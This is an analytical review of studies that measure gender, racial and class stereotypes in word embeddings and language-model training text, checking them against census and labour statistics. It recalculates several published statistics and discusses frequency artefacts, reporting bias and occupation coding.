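Van Loon and colleagues collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on a sample from all the areas, then trained it further on 500,000 tweets from each area separately. For each area they measured how much closer African American first names were to unpleasant words, using the names and words from Caliskan and colleagues. They compared this score with five other measures of racial attitudes or inequality. The table shows the strength of each relationship, on a scale where 0 means none.

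| Measure for each area | No controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (reaction times) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias (stated feelings) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

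Without controls, all five relationships were statistically significant, and a researcher who looked only at the first two might have concluded that the method worked. The negative relationships cast doubt on that conclusion, because tweets appeared less biased in areas where White residents expressed more racial resentment. After van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, none of the five was significant. Black names are rare in tweets from places where few Black Americans live, and the Black share of the population accounts for more than half of the variation in name frequency.

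Van Loon and colleagues call the bias they detected a complete artefact of the method, which slightly overstates the results in the table. A relationship can lose statistical significance without disappearing, and the relationship with segregation is the same size under both controls. Still, the usual social and economic controls, such as poverty, education and population density, had left all five relationships significant, so a careful researcher could easily have missed the problem.

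Word frequency can distort ethnic scores as well as gender ones. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini and colleagues measured how far 4,641 words leaned towards "african" or "european" in Wikipedia. They then varied the frequency of "european" from about 10,000 to 1,000,000 occurrences by deleting or duplicating random sentences that contained it, which kept its typical contexts the same. The scores changed substantially. In GloVe vectors, frequent words moved towards the more frequent group word, and rare words moved towards the rarer one. In a related test on shuffled text, similarity depended on frequency whether they used cosines or distances, so the distance score that Garg and colleagues chose does not avoid the problem.

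The same effect could influence the comparison with the census. White surnames are presumably much more common in American news than Asian ones, so some job titles might lean towards the Asian surnames merely because the titles are rare. If Asian Americans are also more common in jobs with rare titles, such as "physicist" or "statistician", the scores will correlate with the census.

Moderate correlations with rarity could produce the Asian result. If the rarity of a job title correlated at 0.5 with both its score and the Asian share, rarity alone would give a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between score and share, which is the entire observed correlation. For the Hispanic result, both correlations would have to be about 0.73, which is much less likely. Garg and colleagues could have checked this by adding word frequency to the ethnic regressions, as they did for gender and adjectives, but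 those regressions contain only the census figures.

### Frequent names and famous people

Van Loon and colleagues recommend controlling for the frequency of names or using vectors with frequency information removed. Later work on surnames shows that choosing frequent names is not a safe alternative. Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, trained GloVe vectors on the Corpus of Historical American English for 1900 to 1999. They measured how much closer Asian surnames were than White surnames to twenty words for outsiders from Garg and colleagues, such as "devious" and "bizarre".

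The bias score was higher for the surnames that appeared most often, so a list of frequent names exaggerated the bias against Asian people as a whole. Rare surnames are therefore not the only source of error. Vallebueno and colleagues suggest that the most frequent names tend to belong to historical figures, such as Mao. Passages about Mao in American books are poor evidence of how those books describe Chinese American families. Garg and colleagues kept the twenty most frequent names, which makes this kind of error more likely.

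Vallebueno and colleagues propose keeping rare surnames and calculating how uncertain each vector is, so that names with little text widen the margin of error instead of being excluded. Using this method on each decade separately, they found no significant trend in the link between Asian surnames and outsider words. Garg and colleagues had reported a steady decline, interrupted around the Second World War. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Vallebueno and colleagues used less text per decade, a different program and a longer list of names, all of which could hide a real decline. But researchers need to test the decline with this uncertainty included before relying on it.

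## From occupations to character traits

Many stereotypes concern character, such as which group people think of as honest, greedy or clever. There are no official counts of such traits, but researchers can check a method on occupations and then assume that it also works for character. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) checked their results for 143 occupations against official statistics, then applied the same procedure to 100 traits.

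They also wanted to study combinations of groups, such as Black women or rich men, which social scientists call intersections. This is awkward with an ordinary word embedding, which has a vector for "Black" and another for "women" but none for "Black women".

### Five steps from a word to a quadrant

Charlesworth and colleagues call their solution Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction (FISE). It has five steps:

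1. Choose the target words (occupations or traits) and a list of twelve group words for each of six groups: men, women, White people, Black people, the rich and the poor.
2. For each target word, calculate the cosine similarity to every word on a group's list, and average the results.
3. Subtract the average for one group from the average for its opposite. Men minus women gives the word's position on a gender axis, and the same subtraction gives a race axis and a class axis.
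4. Draw two of the axes at right angles and plot each target word at its two positions. The axes divide the plot into four quadrants, one for each combination of groups.
5. Count the words in each quadrant and examine what they have in common.

The group words are ordinary labels, such as "rich", "wealthy" and "affluent", so the procedure can cover groups that can't be identified by surname. The race lists also include nationality words. "American" is on the White list because earlier research found that people tend to associate being American with being White.

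The example below places "accountant" on the gender and race axes, using invented similarities.

| Axis | Average similarity to one group | Average similarity to the other | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | men: 0.24 | women: 0.20 | 0.04 towards men |
| Race | White: 0.19 | Black: 0.13 | 0.06 towards White |

These positions put "accountant" in the quadrant for White men, which is where Charlesworth and colleagues found it. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 58.8% of American accountants and auditors in 2022 were women, 76.1% were White and 9.7% were Black. These figures put the occupation in the quadrant for White women, so it counts as a miss.

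The procedure ignores how far a word lies from the axes, so an occupation that leans towards men by 0.001 counts as much as one that leans by 0.1.

### Group totals

For the occupation check, Charlesworth and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of Common Crawl, as Caliskan and colleagues did in 2017. (Aylin Caliskan is an author of both papers.) Charlesworth's team first compared the number of occupations in each quadrant.

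| Group | Share of occupations in official data | Share of occupations in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 48% | 59% |
| White women | 37% | 20% |
| Black men | 10% | 12% |
| Black women | 5% | 9% |

White men have the most occupations in both columns and Black women the fewest. Charlesworth and colleagues report that the two columns don't differ significantly (p = 0.06) and treat this as a sign of accuracy.

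Their p-value appears to come from an error. They used a chi-squared test, which needs the number of occupations in each group, but they seem to have entered percentages instead, which treats the 143 occupations as 100. Entering percentages exactly reproduces their published statistic of 7.53 and their statistics for the other two pairs of axes. With 143 occupations, the same differences give a statistic of about 10.8 and a p-value of about 0.01, so the embedding differs significantly from the official data on gender and race. For gender and class, the p-value falls from 0.14 to about 0.05.

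Even the corrected p-values are approximate, because the test assumes two separate samples, and these are the same occupations labelled twice. A non-significant result would also be weak evidence of agreement, since the test can miss a large difference when the sample is small.

Matching totals don't show that the individual occupations match. If an embedding placed "nurse" with men and "plumber" with women, the two errors would cancel out and the totals would still match.

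### Three baselines for individual occupations

Charlesworth and colleagues also checked whether each occupation fell in the correct quadrant. The share that did was 57% for gender and race, 47% for gender and class, and 51% for race and class. They report that none of these figures differs significantly from chance.

Their statistics imply that they took chance to be 50%. For gender and race, 57% of 143 is 81 hits, which leaves 62 misses. A 50% baseline predicts 71.5 of each, and the standard test, which takes half a unit off each difference, gives:

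2 × (9.5 − 0.5)² ÷ 71.5 = 2.27

The paper uses a 50% baseline, which would make sense for a choice between two answers. Here there are four quadrants, so a random pick would be right only 25% of the time. All three hit rates are far better than that, and the method is therefore stronger than the paper suggests.

Random guessing is a very easy baseline to beat, however, because the groups differ so much in size. Always answering "White men" would be right for 48% of occupations. Another useful comparison shuffles the embedding's own labels among the occupations at random, keeping the total for each label the same. This shows how many correct answers would come merely from using the common labels often. For gender and race, the expected score is 37%, the sum of 0.59 × 0.48 for White men and the corresponding products for the other three groups.

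| Axes | Hit rate | Random guess | Embedding's labels shuffled | Always the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race | 57% | 25% | 37% | 48% (White men) |
| Gender and class | 47% | 25% | 27% | 33% (rich men) |
| Race and class | 51% | 25% | 37% | 53% (rich White people) |

The embedding beats shuffled labels by 14 to 20 percentage points, so it contains information about who does which job. But it does slightly worse than always naming the largest group on race and class, and beats that rule by nine points, or about a dozen occupations, on gender and race.

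Many of the misses probably come from a tilt towards men across all the occupations. The embedding places 71% of the occupations on the men's side, but men are the majority in only 58% according to the official data. At least 13% of the occupations, or about 18, must therefore be held mostly by women but placed on the men's side. The paper's examples of misses on gender ("judge", "analyst", "accountant" and "bartender") are all of this kind.

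Such a lean would not affect a correlation, which may be why these results look so much worse than the correlation of 0.90 that Caliskan and colleagues found. Moving the dividing line on the gender axis might correct many of the errors.

### Clear-cut occupations

Charlesworth and colleagues offer a different explanation. Women made up only 55 to 59% of the workers in those four occupations, so the occupations were not clearly men's or women's work in the official data either. The researchers repeated the check with stricter rules, counting an occupation as men's work only if fewer than 30% of its workers were women, and as women's work only if more than 70% were. They also left out occupations that were ambiguous on race or class.

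The hit rates rose to 69% for gender and race, 70% for gender and class, and 70% for race and class. The paper reports all three as significantly better than chance, though the result for race and class narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold (its statistic of 3.70 corresponds to p = 0.054). The baseline again seems to have been 50%, which makes the test stricter than random guessing would require.

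The stricter rules removed most of the occupations. The published statistics are consistent with 29 hits out of 42, 23 out of 33 and 19 out of 27, and with so few occupations the 95% intervals are wide (53% to 82% for gender and race). The accuracy of always guessing the largest group also depends on which occupations remain. If White men were the correct answer for 29 of the 42 clear-cut occupations, always answering "White men" would do as well as the embedding. The main article doesn't make this comparison.

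The authors conclude that where the real-world signal is unclear, language "will accurately reflect such ambiguity". The errors alone can't establish this, because a method that added random noise to every score would also make most of its errors on evenly split occupations. If the authors are right, these occupations should lie close to the dividing line in the embedding. They could test this by correlating each occupation's position with its official share.

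### What counts as a Black occupation

White workers greatly outnumber Black workers in almost every American occupation, so occupations can't be divided by which group is larger. The paper instead classes an occupation as relatively more White if the White share exceeds the Black share by more than 50 percentage points, and as relatively more Black otherwise. The table applies this rule to some of the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2022.

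| Occupation | White | Black | Gap in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 77.0% | 12.6% | 64.4 | |
| Accountants and auditors | 76.1% | 9.7% | 66.4 | relatively more White |
| Logisticians | 74.0% | 18.0% | 56.0 | relatively more White |
| Software developers | 55.0% | 5.7% | 49.3 | relatively more Black |

Software development gets the "Black" label although Black workers are less than half as common there as in the workforce as a whole. The gap between the White and Black shares is small because 36.4% of software developers are Asian. Logisticians get the "White" label although their Black share is more than three times that of software developers. An embedding that placed "developer" on the White side would be marked wrong, though few people would call that a mistake.

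Some labels also depend on the year of the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* for 2021 lists judges as 71.3% White and 22.0% Black, a gap of 49.3 points. By the 50-point rule, the 2021 figures would make "judge" an occupation of Black women. Charlesworth and colleagues, who used figures for 2022, label it an occupation of White women.

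A cut-off at the national gap of 64.4 points would be at least as easy to defend. It would move logisticians, and presumably many other occupations, to the Black side, changing both the group totals and the hit rates. The embedding's dividing line is the point where the two average similarities are equal. That point need not correspond to a gap of 50 percentage points, so the rough match in the totals partly reflects the choice of cut-off.

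These data are also hard to use for checking intersections of race and sex, because the Bureau's annual tables combine the two only for broad categories. For example, 24.4% of employed Black women worked in service occupations in 2022, compared with 18.3% of employed Black men. For individual occupations, the tables give the share of women and the share of Black workers separately.

Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, of whom 60 are White women, 10 are White men and 30 are Black men. Women are the majority and the racial gap is 40 points, so the rule labels it an occupation of Black women, although it employs none. The official labels, like the embedding's, come from crossing two separate axes. The check can therefore test each axis, but it can't show that crossing them captures anything about Black women in particular.

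### Traits, and a reversal in BERT

For the second study, Charlesworth and colleagues took the 50 most positive and 50 most negative words from a list of about 400 traits. In the Common Crawl vectors, 59 of these 100 words fell in the quadrant for White men and only 5 in the quadrant for Black women. The researchers interpret this as the dominance of men and White people in everyday English.

They then repeated the analysis with two sets of vectors from Wikipedia and with BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. With BERT they could describe an intersection directly, in sentences such as "This is a rich Black woman". They extracted the vectors in three ways, and the last column gives the range of the results.

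| Group | GloVe, Common Crawl | GloVe, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 46% | 40% | 26–35% |
| White women | 30% | 21% | 24% | 45–61% |
| Black men | 6% | 10% | 15% | 2–9% |
| Black women | 5% | 23% | 21% | 6–19% |

Most of the traits are associated with White people in every version. Men's share of the traits is 55 to 65% in the three ordinary embeddings but only 33 to 37% in BERT. Black women's share rises from 5% to 23% when GloVe is trained on Wikipedia instead of Common Crawl, which puts it slightly above White women's share.

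The authors suggest that ordinary embeddings reflect which groups writers treat as the default, while BERT picks up combinations that stand out, such as a powerful group with a less powerful gender. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the opposite pattern would have been just as easy to explain. They also describe the methods as broadly similar because they differ little overall by a standard measure (0.24 for gender and race, on a scale from 0 to 1). By the same measure, the embedding and the official occupations differed by only 0.19, even though the leading group changed from men to women, so the measure is not much use for deciding whether two methods agree.

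To allow a fair comparison, the axes were rescaled so that each quadrant contained a similar number of traits. Of the traits linked with rich White people, 78% were positive, compared with 21% of those linked with poor Black people. Class made the largest difference, and the rich were associated with both warmth and competence.

### Does success with jobs carry over to traits?

Charlesworth and colleagues write that the occupation results put them "on firmer ground" for studying traits. This argument has some force because both studies used the same group words and the same arithmetic, so the occupations can serve as a positive control for the traits. Charlesworth and colleagues also got similar overall patterns when they cut each list of group words from twelve to four, when they used 200 or 300 traits, and when they replaced the traits with nouns or verbs. Social role theory in psychology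 offers some further support, since it holds that people infer a group's traits partly from the jobs its members usually do.

But the same axis can work for one set of words and fail for another. The word "poor", for example, describes people with little money but also bad service and bad judgement. The second meaning could easily pull "poor" towards "unreliable" and "incompetent" while having little effect on its distance from "plumber". If so, the class axis could do well on occupations and still exaggerate how negatively people write about those with little money. The paper's word lists are meant to limit such problems and should help, but the occupation check can't establish whether they help enough.

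Word frequency raises a similar concern. Traits in the quadrant for White men typically occur about 14,000 times per billion words, compared with about 2,600 for traits in the quadrant for Black women. The paper presents this as further evidence that powerful groups dominate the language. However, Valentini and colleagues found that common words lean towards men even in randomly shuffled text, so at least the gender part of the pattern could be an artefact.

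Evidence from surveys suggests that embeddings reflect beliefs about personality less accurately than beliefs about the gender of jobs. Joseph and Morgan checked how often embeddings put pairs of social categories in the same order as people did, where chance would give 50%. The embeddings were right for 82.1% of beliefs about the gender of occupations, but for only 71.4% of beliefs about the personalities of people from various nations and occupations. Both figures overstate typical accuracy, because Joseph and Morgan chose the best-performing measurement for each dimension. They also found that accuracy depended more on what they measured than on how they measured it, so a method validated on one subject may not be accurate on another.

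Traits add a further difficulty for intersectional groups. Heiserman, in *Intersectional complexity in stereotype content*, asked 1,762 people about the warmth and competence of 360 combinations of gender, sexuality, age, ethnicity and class. Adding up the separate effects of the five categories explained most of the variation in competence between combinations, but only about a third of the variation in warmth. Crossing two separate axes may therefore be a reasonable shortcut for competence, but it will probably miss much of what people think about warmth.

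The axes may not be separate in the embeddings either. *Unequal Representations* (2020) found that both GloVe and BERT represent women as implicitly White and Black people as implicitly male. A trait's position on the gender axis may then partly reflect race, which would matter most for Black women. Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that crossing axes may not suit theories in which an intersection is more than the sum of its parts, but reply that BERT, which processes the whole combination at once, gave broadly similar results. Their reply is fair for race and class, where the methods agree, but not for gender.

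The lack of official counts also matters less than the paper suggests. To study stereotypes, researchers only need to know which groups people *associate* with honesty, and they can find this out with surveys. Garg and colleagues used old surveys for gender and found only weak agreement between the surveys and the embeddings.

Charlesworth and colleagues note that people in surveys often describe the rich as competent but cold, whereas the embedding associates them with warmth. They suggest that indirect measures are more likely to pick up a halo effect, in which one good quality makes a group seem good in every way. The double meanings of "rich" and "poor" could also explain the mismatch. Researchers could check whether it shrinks when they replace those words with less ambiguous ones such as "wealthy" and "impoverished". They could also test the trait scores, including those for Black women,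 directly against ratings like Heiserman's.

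## Why writing departs from head counts

An embedding can represent a text accurately and still disagree with the census, because people who write newspapers and web pages pick subjects that interest their readers, leave out what readers already know, and follow habits of language that treat men as the default. For example, "librarian" leans towards men in Wikipedia.

### What writers leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 0.7 million times and "hugged" 0.6 million times. People mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and more than 101,000 motorcycle crashes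 in 2006.

Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why writing doesn't reflect how common things are. People rarely state what a reader would assume anyway, so they write "a blue pencil" but not "a yellow pencil". They also write more about things they value or find interesting. An encyclopaedia, a novel and a sports page will therefore misrepresent the world in different ways.

The distortion doesn't always change the order. Brown hair was mentioned more often than red hair (595,000 times against 383,000), and it is more common, but an estimate of the number of redheads based on those figures would be far too high. Similarly, a text could exaggerate the number of male nurses and still link nursing with women more strongly than it does plumbing.

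### "Female carpenter" and "male nurse"

If people mention only what is surprising, they should write "female carpenter" and "male nurse" but seldom "male carpenter" or "female nurse". Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) tested this idea in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*. The title refers to an experiment in which people shown a single banana almost always mentioned its colour if it was blue, but never if it was yellow.

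Researchers searched 119 billion words of Reddit discussions and 3 billion words of English Wikipedia for 37 job words, such as "nurse", "driver" and "CEO". A program that analyses grammar picked out cases where a word such as "male" or "female" directly described the job word, so "female physician" counted but "she is a physician" did not. The share of women in each job came from American labour statistics for 2023.

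To measure how far a job is from an even split, they used entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a job in which a fraction p of the workers are women:

genderedness = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Genderedness is 0 for an even split and 1 for a job done entirely by one gender. A job with 90% women and a job with 10% women both score 0.53. Ju and colleagues reasoned that if surprise causes the labels, jobs with high genderedness should get more of them.

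Ju and colleagues found almost no relationship (r = 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). On Reddit, the rate of labelling rose with the share of women in the job, with a correlation of about 0.5 for labels of either gender. The same pattern was weak on Wikipedia (0.20 at most). They conclude that people don't mention a worker's gender more often when it is unusual for the job, as they would the colour of a blue banana, and that jobs done mostly by women may make people think of gender.

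But the genderedness test can't rule out the surprise explanation. Suppose writers label 10% of the workers whose gender is unusual for the job, and 1% of the rest. In a job with 10% women, they label 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9% of all workers. In a job with 40% women, they label 4.6%. The more lopsided job gets fewer labels because it has fewer surprising workers, even though the writers behave as the surprise explanation predicts.

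The job-by-job counts in the paper's appendix allow a more direct test. The last column below shows roughly how many times more likely a worker of the minority gender is to get a label than a worker of the majority gender. This estimate assumes, as Ju and colleagues do, that the people mentioned on Reddit have the same gender mix as the workforce.

| Job | Women in the workforce | "Female" labels | "Male" labels | Minority's chance of a label, relative to majority |
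|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpenter | 3.5% | 315 | 454 | 19 times |
| CEO | 29.2% | 9,846 | 4,397 | 5 times |
| nurse | 88.1% | 11,889 | 24,441 | 15 times |
| hairdresser | 93.1% | 681 | 752 | 15 times |
| secretary | 94.8% | 2,323 | 1,405 | 11 times |

For "nurse", there are 2.06 "male" labels for every "female" one, but only 0.135 men for every woman in the workforce, so male nurses are labelled by gender about 15 times as often per person as female nurses (2.06 ÷ 0.135). By this calculation, the minority gender is labelled at a higher rate in 35 of the 37 jobs, all except "janitor" and "writer". The counts therefore fit the surprise hypothesis much better than the published conclusion suggests.

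Surprise may be only part of the explanation. People who argue about gender in general and mention male and female nurses equally often would produce a similar pattern. Ju and colleagues read 80 of the Reddit comments and found that most of those containing "female carpenter", "female nurse" or "male nurse" were about gender in occupations, and many were offensive.

Labels alone would be a very poor measure of who does which job. Across the 37 jobs, the female share of the labels correlates only weakly with women's share of the workforce, at about 0.20 for labels on Reddit and 0.29 for those on Wikipedia. With so few jobs, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

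Word embeddings do much better than this, probably because gender labels are rare. On Reddit, only 1.5% of mentions of "nurse" and 0.3% of mentions of "carpenter" have one. Pronouns are far more common, and their use depends less on whether the person's gender is unusual, since a writer who refers back to a nurse will usually need "she" or "he" either way. But "male" and "female" are among the group words that Caliskan and colleagues used, so phrases like "male nurse" have some influence on the score.

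### Famous people and forgotten jobs

The totals published by Ju and colleagues also show how unevenly people write about different jobs.

| Word | Mentions in Wikipedia | Mentions on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| writer | 440,711 | 3,804,680 |
| secretary | 343,292 | 623,470 |
| cashier | 3,767 | 708,872 |
| receptionist | 2,405 | 139,164 |

The word "secretary" appears 143 times as often as "receptionist" on Wikipedia, presumably because Wikipedia often mentions secretaries of state. On Reddit, where people discuss their own jobs and shopping trips, "cashier" is more common than "secretary". An embedding trained on Wikipedia has little data on cashiers.

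The people in the text may also be atypical of their occupation. Ju and colleagues warn of a "fame bias" in Wikipedia. Gordon and Van Durme give an extreme example from Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge. Its software once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had information about from that period was famous.

Writing about famous people strengthens the association between job words and men, because most famous people are men. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to a study cited in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024).

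### Men as the default

English speakers have long used "he" and "man" for people in general. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) examined whether this habit goes beyond a few generic words. Using word vectors from over 600 billion words of web pages, they measured the cosine similarity of 30 words for people, such as "person", "somebody" and "folks", to 36 words for men and 38 words for women.

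The words for people were closer to words for men (0.16) than to words for women (0.14). In a second set of vectors, trained with GloVe, the gap was larger (0.19 against 0.15). The gap remained in both sets when the researchers removed "he", "him", "man" and similar words, and their female counterparts, from the lists. But "he" was still in the training text, so its generic uses may have moved words such as "person" closer to other words for men.

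Bailey and colleagues found the same bias when they compared words for men and women with 538 character traits. Words for women were closer to traits that raters considered typical of women than to those considered typical of men, while words for men were about equally close to both.

If job words behave in the same way, a masculine default could produce the lean towards men that Garg and colleagues found in old books for occupations split evenly between men and women. The lean would be a real feature of the text, but it would not show that the writers thought of any particular job as men's work. Word frequency can produce a similar lean, so the lean alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

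### An invented newspaper

A small example shows how these habits combine. A town has 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and its newspaper mentions each nurse ten times a year, which makes 900 mentions of women and 100 of men. In the table, a female word is a word such as "she" or "female" that appears next to "nurse". Each row adds one habit to the row above.

| How the newspaper writes | Female words | Male words | Female share |
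|---|---|---|---|
| It shows gender in 20% of all mentions | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| It shows gender in 10% of mentions of women and 60% of mentions of men | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| One male nurse becomes famous and gets 50 extra mentions | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| It also prints 20 general sentences such as "a nurse must wash his hands" | 90 | 110 | 45% |

The newspaper treats "his" as neutral, but it otherwise prints nothing false about the town's nurses and never suggests that nursing is men's work. Even so, a count of the words around "nurse" now leans slightly towards men.

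Whether an embedding would also lean towards men depends on the rest of the text. In Wikipedia, "he" is more than three times as common as "she". A female share of 45% is high by comparison, and a score that corrects for how common each word is would still associate "nurse" with women.

Writing habits change the percentages for jobs more easily than they change the order of the jobs. If the town also has 100 mechanics, 10 of them women, the habit in the second row gives them 60 female words and 90 male ones, a female share of 40%. The gap between nurses and mechanics shrinks from 80 points to 20, but nurses still have the higher female share. The order would reverse only if the newspaper showed gender more than nine times as often for untypical workers as for typical ones, because the majority in each job is nine times the size of the minority. The labels for nurses on Reddit pass this kind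 of threshold, since women outnumber men by about 7 to 1 in nursing but men are about 15 times as likely to get a label.

### Direct counts in web text

Some researchers count gendered references to jobs directly in the text instead of using embeddings. Thaler and colleagues did this with Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion words and word fragments for training language models. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the female and male words that appeared in the same sentence as the job. Only 28 occupations had more female words than male ones, and in most occupations the female share of these words was lower than women's share of workers in American labour statistics.

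They also calculated how far each sector was from an even balance, on a scale where 0 means equal numbers of female and male words and 0.5 means words of only one gender. Construction scored 0.37, and healthcare support, where most workers are women, scored 0.01. The text greatly understates women's majority in healthcare support but still clearly shows men's majority in construction. Part of the understatement may come from the counting method, because "he thanked the nurse" adds a male word to the total for nurses.

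In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses that developers used to train a language model. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, yet most occupations leaned towards men, so a general shortage of female words doesn't explain the lean in this data. A program classified each worker's gender from the surrounding text. It could return "none", but may sometimes have labelled a worker as a man when the text didn't specify. Gadhia and colleagues use the labour statistics as a reference point and state that models need not match them.

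### Gendered references in 43,368 French texts

The comparison in *Gender bias in machine learning* (Menis–Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) covers whole groups of occupations. It draws on 200,920 English, French and Greek texts from two collections that developers use to train translation systems and language models. A language model found the job words, and a second step matched each one to an international classification of occupations. The researchers identified each worker's gender from the grammatical form of the job word, then any pronoun attached to it, then references elsewhere in the text.

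The 43,368 French texts contained 4,000 job words, of which 2,590 had an identifiable gender. The table compares these with the French workforce in the European Union's Labour Force Survey.

| Group | Women in the workforce | Masculine / feminine references | Women in the texts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 28% | 94 / 49 | 34% | 0.76 |
| Professionals | 51% | 185 / 121 | 40% | 1.56 |
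| Technicians | 57% | 213 / 149 | 41% | 1.90 |
| Clerical workers | 72% | 30 / 7 | 19% | 10.9 |
| Service and sales | 68% | 117 / 120 | 51% | 2.03 |
| Farming, forestry, fishery | 22% | 138 / 10 | 7% | 3.98 |
| Craft and trades | 10% | 227 / 223 | 50% | 0.11 |
| Machine operators | 18% | 88 / 33 | 27% | 0.57 |
| Elementary occupations | 58% | 759 / 19 | 2% | 56 |
| Armed forces | 12% | 6 / 2 | 25% | 0.43 |

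The odds ratio is the number of men per woman in the texts divided by the number of men per woman in the workforce. A ratio above 1 means that the texts have more men per woman than the workforce does. For clerical workers, the texts have 30 ÷ 7 = 4.29 masculine references for each feminine one, while the workforce has 0.393 men for each woman, so the odds ratio is 10.9 (the paper prints 10.88).

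The table gives recalculated ratios because some of the printed ones don't match the published counts. For managers, the printed ratio is 1.31, but the counts give the inverse, 0.76, which means the texts lean slightly less towards men than the workforce does. The difference isn't statistically significant either way (p = 0.129).

The clerical result rests on only 37 references, and the 95% interval for its odds ratio runs from roughly 5 to 25. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but French grammar might explain some of it. French uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, so *les employés* can describe an office of nine women and one man. A method that infers gender from the noun's form would count this as a masculine reference.

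English nouns rarely have this problem, so the English texts are a useful check. In them, 39% of the gendered references to clerical workers were feminine, while women held 70% of clerical jobs in Britain. This gap is smaller than in French but still large. The English texts also significantly underrepresented women as managers, with 20% of the gendered references against 37% of the jobs, so the lack of a gap for French managers is not a general result. However, the researchers could identify a gender for only 5.5% of the job words in the English texts, and those cases may be untypical.

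Two of the French results look more like errors than habits of writing. Elementary occupations, such as cleaning and labouring, account for 30% of gendered references but only 8% of French workers, and almost all of the references are masculine. In craft and trades, half the references are feminine although 90% of the workers are men. A few common nouns matched to the wrong occupational group could produce both.

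Across the ten groups, women's share in the texts is almost uncorrelated with their share of the workforce. If an embedding had produced this result, most researchers would say it had failed the positive control. Menis–Mastromichalakis and colleagues instead write that the mismatch should not suggest the method is "inherently flawed", and attribute it mainly to biases in the data. They may be partly right, but their comparison can't separate biased texts from mistakes in finding, matching and classifying the job words. Someone would have to check a sample of the references by hand to tell them apart.

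### Interpreting a mismatch

A mismatch with the census can mean that the method produced an error, that the text covers an unusual selection of workers, that writers pointed out the exceptions, or that they used masculine words for everyone. It can also mean that the writers held a stereotype. The size of the mismatch doesn't show which cause is responsible, and several may affect the same job.

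Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing the text or the count. Counting each named person only once would remove most of the effect of fame. Deleting phrases such as "male nurse" before training would show how much the exceptions matter. Replacing generic uses of "he" with "they" would show how much masculine defaults matter, though those uses are hard to find reliably. For stereotypes, the best evidence so far is a comparison with human judgements, such as the one Garg and colleagues made with the residuals of 44 occupations.

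These writing habits may also shape what readers believe. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research finding that blind people's beliefs about animal colours are consistent with the incomplete information in sighted people's language. Someone who knows librarians only from Wikipedia could likewise picture a man. Researchers should remove the effect of fame when studying how writers describe ordinary librarians, but not when studying what readers might learn from the text.

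## What the census counts and what it leaves out

An embedding can also fail to match the census because the official figure is wrong or covers different workers from those in the text. Each figure depends on what census takers asked, whom they asked and how the answers were classified, all of which have changed since 1910.

### One list of jobs for every decade

The Census Bureau has revised its list of occupations for almost every census. *Proposed Category System for 1960-2000 Census Occupations* (Meyer and Osborne, 2005) counts 287 occupations in the 1950 list and 543 in the 2000 list. To compare decades, researchers need a single list. IPUMS, the database that Garg and colleagues used, provides one in its OCC1950 variable. This variable gives workers in every census the job code they would have had in 1950.

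IPUMS USA's *Integrated Occupation and Industry Codes and Occupational Standing Variables in the IPUMS* gives practical reasons for choosing the 1950 codes. The year 1950 is near the middle of the series, and nearly all the samples from before 1940 already used those codes. For later censuses, IPUMS staff relied on tables in which the Census Bureau had classified the same people under both an old list and a new one.

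The old and new categories often don't match one to one, so IPUMS puts everyone in a category where the largest share of them would go. For example, 60% of the "archivists and curators" of 1970 would have been "miscellaneous social scientists" in 1960, so OCC1950 puts all of them with the social scientists. This misclassifies the other 40%, who would have been in a leftover category for professionals. The largest share may also be less than half. In an example from Meyer and Osborne, only 37% of a 1970 category of retail sales workers went to its largest successor in 1980, people who sell cars and boats.

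IPUMS USA's *OCC1950* warns that the conversion is "particularly problematic for 1980 onward", because the Bureau reorganised its list in 1980 and again in 2000. But the conversion is probably not the main reason the book vectors fitted the census worst in 1990. The fit for 1980 was one of the better ones, and the Google News vectors fitted the 2015 figures better still.

### Jobs with no category

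The 1950 list has no category for computer programmers. In the mapping that Meyer and Osborne reproduce, the programmers of 1980 and 1990 go into the leftover category for professionals, along with teachers' aides, educational counsellors and announcers. Suppose the category contained 500 programmers, 30% of them women, and 500 teachers' aides, 90% of them women. Women would make up 60% of the category, and a researcher who used that figure for "programmer" would conclude that most programmers were women. Garg and colleagues don't have this problem because "programmer" is not on their list of occupations.

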